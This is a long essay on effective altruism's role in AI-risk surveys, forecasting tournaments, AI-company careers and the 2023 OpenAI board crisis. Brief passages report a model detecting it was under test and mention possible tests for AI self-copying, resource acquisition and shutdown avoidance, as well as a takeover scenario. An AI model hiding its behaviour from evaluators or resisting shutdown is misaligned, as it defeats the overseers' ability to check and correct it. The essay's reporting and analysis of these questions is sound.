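AI Impacts invites people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals to take its surveys. In September 2026 it released the answers it had collected in December 2024, which *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports in detail. The median estimate had doubled since 2023, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Respondents tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small group moving from one to the other can double the median. In the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 38% and 51% of respondents already gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Researchers also disagree widely, and Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the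 2024 answers ran from 1% to 25%.

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied. The 2023 survey had a 15% response rate, and a reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspects that researchers who are unconcerned about AI may have ignored the invitation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises the framing of the questions and notes AI Impacts' links to effective altruism. MIRI once hosted AI Impacts, so its leaders are not neutral about the answer. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team tried to limit bias in who replied by giving people few clues about the questions before they agreed to take part.

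AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and 51% of the 1,489 people who answered the extinction questions, or about 760 researchers, put the risk at 10% or more. If everyone who did not answer considers the risk smaller than that, only about 4% of those contacted put it that high. The survey therefore can't establish what most AI researchers believe, but it shows that hundreds of published researchers consider the danger substantial.

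AI researchers do not necessarily think about extinction often. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 of them, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open question, according to Portfolio. A researcher can put extinction or disempowerment at 10% and still worry more about disinformation. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% considered AI's help in spreading false information a substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same of a powerful AI system with the wrong goals.

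Experts also differ in how familiar they are with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a small survey of AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. The arguments may persuade people who study them, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to study them, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

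AI Impacts' respondents probably include too few employees of the leading AI companies, which now publish less. They also answered before the incidents of 2026. Some current and former employees of these companies have since given higher figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% and Geoffrey Irving, who formerly worked there and at OpenAI, said about 50%. Palisade Research, which published the interviews, found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are unrepresentative.

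Geoffrey Hinton, who belongs to neither movement, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

### Members and people close to the movements

The EA Survey's ratings of causes do not measure how likely members think extinction is, and the available surveys of probabilities cover much narrower groups. In *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people who worked on long-term AI risk, mostly at organisations close to the movements. Their median estimate of 30% covers any future drastically worse than it could have been, including futures in which nobody dies. Bensinger acknowledged that respondents' answers might have been influenced by knowing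 who wrote the survey.

The 2026 figure of 25% comes from people who attended a summit on existential risk, most of whom had chosen careers in the subject. Interest alone can also produce a high average, because people who consider the danger negligible rarely attend events about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median of 40–60% before a discussion, on a question adapted from AI Impacts.

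### Superforecasters against experts

Superforecasters are people who have predicted events such as elections and wars, months or a few years ahead, far more accurately than most. The Forecasting Research Institute's records show that in 2022 it brought 80 of them together with 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

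In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months. The experts finished with a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the superforecasters with 1%. The two groups differed most on AI.

The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the two groups' estimates may therefore come from the movement's influence, or from what led those people to it, rather than from expertise. The superforecasters' estimates may also be unreliable, because nobody has shown that skill at predicting next year's elections carries over to unprecedented events decades away.

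### Why the two sides could not persuade each other

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, and published the study as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". The participants were eleven experts who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the findings.

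The concerned participants thought that building something more capable than people was dangerous by default, so anyone confident of safety had to explain why. The sceptics considered extinction an extreme outcome and wanted strong evidence before giving it a high probability. They also expected slower change in the physical world and thought people would respond to danger as it arose. Both groups considered it likely that by 2100 AI systems would outperform people at nearly all economically important work.

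The question was whether AI would cause extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovered, by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The strict definition of collapse excluded a future in which AI systems rule over a large and prosperous population. The groups were also far apart on a catastrophe that could leave billions of people alive. When the institute asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

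The institute concluded that the gap was not due to the participants misunderstanding each other. Disagreement about the next few years explained only a little of it. The most useful test they found was whether independent evaluators would report before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. The attack on Hugging Face shares some features with that test, but on those forecasts even a clear positive result would have left most of the disagreement in place.

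The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause one of a broader set of very bad outcomes, including extinction, in that time. Many sceptics therefore saw AI as a serious danger that would arrive slowly enough for people to deal with it this century. Open Philanthropy funded the study, but the funder's sympathies can't easily explain why the sceptics held to their views.

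### Who has been right so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. Three of the AI questions were about tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a fourth was about whether an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts gave the actual results on these four questions an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

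Other forecasters have predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over its own development. One of its two endings is human extinction. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, though most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule. This was a self-assessment, but the error it reported counted against the group. The group has since returned to its original date. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites its November 2026 update, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

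These results are a reason to trust the tournament's experts more than its superforecasters on how fast AI improves. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on whether training gives AI systems the intended goals and whether people can stop a system with the wrong ones. No resolved question in the tournament tested either. The institute also found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

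In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert on the panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10%, five times as high, if it matched or surpassed the best humans by then. In the 2023 study, the concerned participants' estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics'. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different people and outcomes, but disagreement about the speed of AI progress alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large.

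Time will not settle the matter quickly either. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, the first will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. This raises the odds in favour of the second forecaster by a factor of only 99.9 ÷ 90 = 1.11, so someone who began by trusting them equally should then be about 53% confident in the second. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare their forecasts. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related complaint that scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof.

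### Are these numbers measurements?

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of sudden transformation, say estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider how a forecaster could justify a probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier drivers, but there are no earlier cases of superintelligence. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no such theory predicts how AI systems and governments will behave. That leaves personal judgment, and they think expressing it as a percentage makes speculation look like knowledge. Even a good forecasting record would not help much, because forecasters can't demonstrate skill at predicting such rare events.

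Survey answers depend on how the question is worded. In 2024, AI Impacts' respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. But when asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098, although the two events sound almost the same. In 2023, the median probability given for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI was 5%. When AI Impacts asked a different group about the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI, the median was 10%, even though the narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says members of the public gave drastically lower estimates when they could answer in odds, with examples of rare events for comparison.

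Molly Hickman, a forecaster who worked at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that stated probabilities make people accountable, because others can see who has predicted AI progress well, and that probabilities can be used alongside scenarios and other kinds of analysis. Officials who decline to put a number on the risk are also still judging it. A government that does nothing about extinction is acting as if the danger were small or beyond its control. A vague phrase such as "highly unlikely" could mean 10% or one in a million.

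Hickman's reply justifies asking for the numbers, but it does not show that they are accurate. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) takes a middle position. It accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available, but recommends that analysts also use methods that express uncertainty without a probability. Legislators can test a proposal by asking whether it would still be sensible if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. Requiring companies to report serious AI incidents imposes little burden and is easy to defend whether the risk is 1% or 10%. Halting AI development would burden the public far more, and a survey median is too weak a basis for it.

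## Working inside AI companies to make them safer

Many members of both movements who feared AI did not oppose the companies building it. They funded those companies, took jobs at them or founded new ones. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not worried people take part.
2. Whoever builds it will largely determine how safe it is.
3. Worried people can gain influence over the leading companies and keep it.
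4. Their involvement lowers the danger more than it raises it by speeding up the race.

If all four premises are true, people who fear AI should fund, join or found the companies most likely to build it. MIRI's leaders, who want governments to halt development, reject the first.

### Routes into the companies

An early investor can ask for a board seat, and in 2017 a large donor to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, also got one. Most people took the slower route of applying for jobs. 80,000 Hours lists safety roles at AI companies on its job board, and fellowships such as MATS pair newcomers with mentors, some of whom work at the companies. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), describes online forums where people urged one another to work at the major labs, especially OpenAI and DeepMind, which they thought needed more watchdogs. Nolan and Forlini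 add that these recruits had high hopes for AI as well as fears.

Some people moved from the movement's funders to AI companies. Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Karnofsky had joined Anthropic earlier that year.

### DeepMind

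Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, a goal that few investors then took seriously. The Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute had already given Legg a $10,000 prize for his research on superintelligence. In 2011 he told an interviewer on LessWrong that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century.

Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010, partly in the hope of meeting Peter Thiel, who funded it. Hassabis got Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess, and Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, became one of DeepMind's first investors. Tallinn invested as well and joined the board.

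Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the early backers lost any influence they had. The founders had reportedly insisted on an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. In 2026 Alexander Turner, who had led the work on the theorem about power-seeking, left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* reports that the deal permits "killer drones", which would mean the ban did not last.

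### OpenAI and the $30 million grant

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly because they did not want Google to control the most powerful AI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended granting OpenAI $10m a year for three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader plan, in which Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. He expected to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and serious study of future policy problems.

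In *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy said it valued this influence more than the research its money would pay for. It reasoned that if AI transformed society within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that only studied the risks. It wanted to be close to a group that employed top researchers and was trying to build such AI, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best.

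Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. This was a clear conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which companies mattered, and at least two of them worked for the organisation it was funding. Their view of OpenAI's importance did prove correct. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures and took down most of the old ones, saying in its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* that some had needlessly invaded people's privacy.

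In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI wanted the endorsement of people known for worrying about AI more than it wanted the money. A participant in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* disagreed, saying that young organisations commonly offer seats to major backers and that Altman had simply invited Open Philanthropy to join in.

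In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Nobody has given a convincing public answer. Another participant in the forum discussion points out that a single director's influence is hard to isolate, because nobody knows what the board would have decided without him. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year and was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023.

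### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020. Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left around the same time, and in 2021 they announced Anthropic. Hao reports that they thought Altman did not take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously enough. They also distrusted him, partly because he had not been open with them about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124m in May 2021. According to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, he and Dario Amodei had become close through effective altruism, and Tallinn did not expect the investment to make money. Moskovitz also invested. NDTV Profit says he invested through Open Philanthropy, but Anthropic's announcement named him personally. Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic* says effective altruism helped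 bring in much of the company's early venture capital.

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested a much larger sum in Anthropic, about $500m, in return for non-voting shares. After FTX collapsed, the people winding it up sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3bn, mostly to investors with no connection to the movement. By then Amazon and Google had promised Anthropic billions of dollars, so it no longer depended for money on the donors and investors close to effective altruism who had helped it start.

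### Would someone have built it anyway?

After about 2017, companies would almost certainly have developed powerful language models without effective altruists' help. Google researchers published the Transformer that year, and Google had powerful language models of its own before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Microsoft invested $1bn in OpenAI in 2019, more than 30 times Open Philanthropy's grant. Isaac and Conger's *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* notes that Chinese start-ups now make competitive models too.

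The early years are less clear, because DeepMind had few other potential backers in 2010. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and had perhaps done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, but he knew better than most people why the founders started OpenAI.

The premise also leaves out timing. If people worried about AI risk helped build powerful AI three years sooner than others would have, researchers would have three fewer years to learn how to control it.

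People inside the companies still rely on this premise. Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic after working at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly". That belief is hard to disprove from inside one company, and staff at a rival can hold it for the same reasons. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto mocks the result as a chain in which people founded OpenAI to stop DeepMind from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and xAI to stop Anthropic. He simplifies the founders' motives, but each new company did give the others one more competitor to fear.

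### How much the builders control

Companies decide how to train a model, which tests it must pass and who may use it, so their staff can do a lot to make AI safer. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a careers guide updated in 2024, mentions Anthropic's "responsible scaling policy" of 2023, a set of rules that tied the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models became. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within about a year, apparently under its influence. Safety researchers at a leading company can also use stronger models and more computing power than most outsiders can.

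Competition limits what the staff can do with this access. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security, which was expensive. However, outside testers found that about half the time, GPT-6 Astra could detect that it was being tested. They told OpenAI that they could not establish whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

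Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety. He thinks Anthropic has not had an incident as serious as the attack on Hugging Face partly because of luck. Evan Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic, says the company is trying its best but has no plan to align a superintelligence. According to Isaac and Conger, the companies worry that agreeing with each other to slow down could break competition law.

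Influence inside a company can also disappear quickly. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin (2026) recounts how OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. He thinks the reasons OpenAI gave them were weak. OpenAI later alleged a more serious breach of trust without saying what it was, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair.

Wiblin also criticises Anthropic for privately promoting a draft federal law. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to stop a company from training a dangerous model, and any order would expire after 45 days. He grants that Anthropic has good reason not to give broad powers to an administration hostile to it. But Anthropic's founders, who started the company because they feared AI, were proposing rules that would make it difficult to stop a company like theirs.

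The second premise is therefore only partly true. Builders have a lot of control over the details of their own systems but much less over the speed of the race, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

### Did the strategy speed up the race?

The Economist says in an editorial in the Hindustan Times that effective altruists probably accelerated AI by creating more labs, but concedes that people who understand the dangers now control the technology "to a degree". Its account of how the labs began fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, because Musk and Altman are not effective altruists and Open Philanthropy's grant came 15 months after they started OpenAI.

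People worried about AI risk probably accelerated AI more through their research than through their donations. Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders had led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's breakthrough 2020 language model. They also worked on scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. These showed companies that bigger models would be worth the money. Hao writes that scaling laws, code generation and training on human feedback all began as safety projects, and that together they made OpenAI's products a commercial success. Christiano's work on human feedback helped make ChatGPT possible.

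*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that OpenAI's push for larger models led Google and others to copy it, and that Anthropic later pushed for larger models too. Google's behaviour supports the first claim. Its managers had been cautious about releasing chatbots to the public, but after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 they declared a "code red" and rushed out a competitor.

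Anthropic's defenders can point to its early restraint. By its own account, the company had a working version of Claude in 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI started one months later by releasing ChatGPT. The episode shows that Anthropic was once willing to give up a commercial lead, but also that holding back alone achieved little. Anthropic has since competed to build the most capable models.

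80,000 Hours gives another reason why acceleration may be less harmful than it looks. If companies slow down now while chipmakers keep making more and better chips, AI may improve much more suddenly when they speed up again. Faster progress today would then give people more time to study systems that are powerful but not yet dangerous. This "hardware overhang" argument assumes that chip supply grows at the same rate whether or not AI companies slow down, but successful AI products bring in money for more chips.

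A last defence is that researchers can't learn to make advanced AI safe without having advanced AI to study. That is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to the best models. Whether it justifies founding another company to build them depends on how good the company is and how much its rivals react. Suppose, with invented figures, that superintelligence would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe if nobody founded a new, more careful company. If someone does found one, the risk becomes

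q × a + (1 − q) × b,

where q is the chance that the careful company gets there first, a is the risk if it does, and b is the risk if a rival does. Say that the careful company would cut the risk to 6%, but the extra competition would raise it to 12% if a rival won. Founding the company then reduces the overall risk only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of winning. If competition forces the careful company to cut corners, so that its own risk is 9%, it needs more than a two-in-three chance. On the other hand, if it persuades its rivals to adopt better safeguards and b falls below 10%, founding it reduces the risk whoever wins.

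So it matters a lot whether other companies copy Anthropic's safeguards or only its speed, and there is evidence of both. Tallinn, who helped fund Anthropic, said in 2023 that a company focused on safety was good to have, but that creating one was also "proliferation". There is strong evidence that people worried about AI risk made powerful AI arrive sooner, though nobody has measured by how much, and much weaker evidence that they have made it safe enough to compensate.

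### Pay and judgment

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. That is roughly 3,250 times the $461m that NDTV Profit gives for 2021, though an early investor's gain would be smaller because the company issued more shares in between. Employees who own shares have a strong financial incentive to believe that their company is doing good.

80,000 Hours warns that some people stay in such jobs longer than they think they should, because companies often reward those who stay. It also warns that people who work with colleagues who are calm about the risk may become calmer themselves, without having heard a good argument. The pressure can continue after they leave. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI ended the practice after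 a public outcry.

None of this proves that people at the companies are wrong about the danger or dishonest about it. Hubinger has kept his job and still says publicly that AI could kill everyone. Isaac and Conger report that colleagues wrote in a group chat, seen by the New York Times, that Coxon had only said in public what they had all been saying. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff openly endorsed his warning. The money seems more likely to persuade people that taking the risk is justified than to make them deny it. Resignations may strengthen this effect, because the people who leave tend to be those with the most doubts. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, quit in February 2026 and wrote about how hard it was to "let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's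 *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

### Whether to take the job

80,000 Hours has grown warier of jobs at AI companies. In June 2023, *Should you work at a leading AI lab* told readers that "many roles" had high potential to reduce the risks, and listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance as an advantage. The August 2024 version says "some roles", and adds that influencing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. Koehler (2024) says in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that events over the previous year had made 80,000 Hours more concerned.

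The updated guide still recommends some of these jobs, such as alignment research or protecting models from theft, but advises against most work that mainly speeds up AI. It also rejects the excuse that someone else would take a harmful job anyway. A company hires the person it expects to do the work best, so turning down the job would probably slow the work at least a little.

Others wanted 80,000 Hours to go further. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* argued that OpenAI had been so manipulative and reckless that organisations in the movement should not help it recruit. The head of the job board agreed with much of the criticism but kept some listings, limited to security and direct safety work, and said that a listing did not endorse the employer. The narrower list does not fully answer the complaint, because a safety researcher doing useful work can still make a company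 look respectable.

By late 2026, 80,000 Hours was urging staff at the companies to put pressure on their employers. In October it told them to ask whether their current project was their best chance to delay AI systems that improve themselves, or to prevent a disaster if such systems arrive. If it wasn't, 80,000 Hours advised them to change projects immediately. 80,000 Hours (2026) lists this advice among its recent posts. In November, Wiblin called on staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak out. He thinks this works because companies fear losing talented people.

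Rodriguez (2026), in *It's still up to us in 2027*, asks listeners who could work on AI safety to apply for jobs before Christmas, and wants people both inside and outside the companies to push them to slow down. She says Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, which funds 80,000 Hours, thinks that how employees use their voice may matter more than anything else they do at work. Rodriguez adds that employees will have this influence only until AI can do their jobs.

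## OpenAI's board and its power to dismiss the chief executive

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned, and Altman had his job back within five days, which showed how much power staff can have over an AI company. Many people blamed effective altruism because two of the four directors who voted against Altman had close ties to the movement. Later evidence suggests that the directors acted mainly because they no longer trusted what Altman told them, although their fears about AI made that distrust more serious.

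### A board with no duty to investors

Training large models cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under its nonprofit and opened it to investors. It capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and the directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. OpenAI warned investors in writing that the company might never make a profit.

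Shareholders in an ordinary company can replace the directors, but OpenAI's directors chose their own successors and nobody else could remove them. The independent directors held no shares. Microsoft had invested $13bn but had no vote or seat on the board. The directors could stop a product they judged bad for humanity, even if investors lost money.

Investors did not seem worried about OpenAI's structure. In early November 2023 Microsoft's president argued that OpenAI's nonprofit status made it more trustworthy than Meta, according to Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023). Less than a week before the board dismissed Altman, Vinod Khosla, whose firm was one of OpenAI's first investors, told a conference that people "get hung up on structure".

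### The six directors

Three directors had left earlier in 2023, and the remaining six could not agree on replacements, so a majority required four votes instead of five. The table lists each director's ties to effective altruism, drawn mostly from Semafor's reporting.

| Director | Position | Ties to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | None known |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chairman of the board | None known |
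| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Shared belief about the danger of AI |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Shared belief about AI; a former colleague of Moskovitz at Facebook and a director of his software company, Asana |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur and RAND scientist | Director of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main institutions, and of the Centre for the Governance of AI |
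| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University think tank | Former employee of Open Philanthropy, which also funded the think tank; director of the Centre for the Governance of AI |

Semafor counts D'Angelo among three directors with "deep ties" to the movement. That overstates his ties, since working with a major donor and sharing some of the donor's worries is much weaker evidence than helping to run the movement's organisations.

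In September 2023 OpenAI told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists", and that the members' dealings with the movement were largely about AI safety. This may have been accurate if none of them used the label. But it was misleading about McCauley, whom William MacAskill had named that year as one of the movement's few "senior figures", and it left out most of Toner's career. So soon after the collapse of FTX, OpenAI had good reason to play down the connection, which Altman's supporters had good reason to emphasize that November.

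### From dismissal to return

On Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with the board from a Las Vegas hotel. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the announcement was about to go out. Altman asked how he could help, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on Karen Hao's book. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had voted for the dismissal. Brockman, the chairman, was not on the call, and they removed him from the board as well.

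OpenAI (2023) announced that a board review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications", which hindered the directors' work. The board gave no examples. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and expected Brockman to stay on as president. Gizmodo reported that Brockman resigned that evening, telling staff that "based on today's news, I quit". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), three more senior people left the same day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

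On Saturday, investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with misconduct or with the company's finances, safety or security. The directors discussed resigning but could not agree with Altman's side on who should replace them.

Talks continued at OpenAI's office on Sunday. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that Murati was by then leading the effort to reinstate Altman. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

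In the staff letter, released on Monday, the signatories told the directors to reinstate Altman and resign, or they might follow him to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. Murati signed first, although she had complained to the board about Altman's management. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

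Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed in principle that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board of former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. Altman did not immediately regain his, and he accepted an investigation into what had happened. OpenAI formally confirmed his return on 29 November and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board.

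### Why four votes were not enough

The directors could legally dismiss Altman. But OpenAI's value lay mostly in its researchers and its access to computing power, and the directors could not force the researchers to stay or anyone to supply computers.

Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. Investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86bn, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. An employee with $2m of shares could lose most of that money if enough colleagues left, whatever she thought of Altman. If she resigned alone, she would give up her job and achieve nothing, but Microsoft's offer meant she could leave with her colleagues and continue the same work. She could see from the letter how many of them were ready to go, and she had less reason to stay as more people signed.

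Toner later said employees believed that either Altman would return with a board he controlled or OpenAI would be destroyed. She also said people were afraid to oppose him. Her account may explain some of the signatures, but many employees clearly wanted him back.

Investors could refuse to put in more money, and some considered suing, though a board with no duty to investors would have had a strong defence. Microsoft was in a better position because it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had the right to use its technology. Nadella said that week that Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI if necessary.

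The staff's threat to move to Microsoft was especially effective against directors who put the mission first. If the staff left, many of them would build similar systems at a company whose directors answered to shareholders, and the nonprofit would control very little. Even a director who thought Altman unfit to run OpenAI could reasonably prefer his return to that outcome.

The directors also made their position worse. According to an early report that Semafor cites, they apparently thought they did not need legal or communications advice. Toner has said they kept the plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had found out. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it does not explain why they had no detailed statement ready after weeks of discussion. Employees had to decide whether to support a leader they knew or accept an accusation for which the directors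 had given no evidence.

Jaan Tallinn, the Anthropic investor, told Semafor that the crisis showed the "fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". He concluded that the world should not rely on them.

### The evidence that the directors distrusted Altman

Toner told the Wall Street Journal soon afterwards that the board had dismissed Altman over a lack of trust, not over AI safety, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. She gave details in a podcast interview in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her claim that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. Toner also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund and had several times misinformed them about the company's safety procedures. Transformer's *Sam Altman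 was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* adds her claim that he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

These examples differ in strength. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a modest research preview and did not expect it to become so popular, so Altman may not have thought the launch worth reporting. Public records show that he owned the fund until 2024, although OpenAI said he had no financial interest in it. The claim about safety procedures is the most important, because directors cannot oversee a company's safety without knowing how it tests its models. Toner has not published the documents that would prove this claim.

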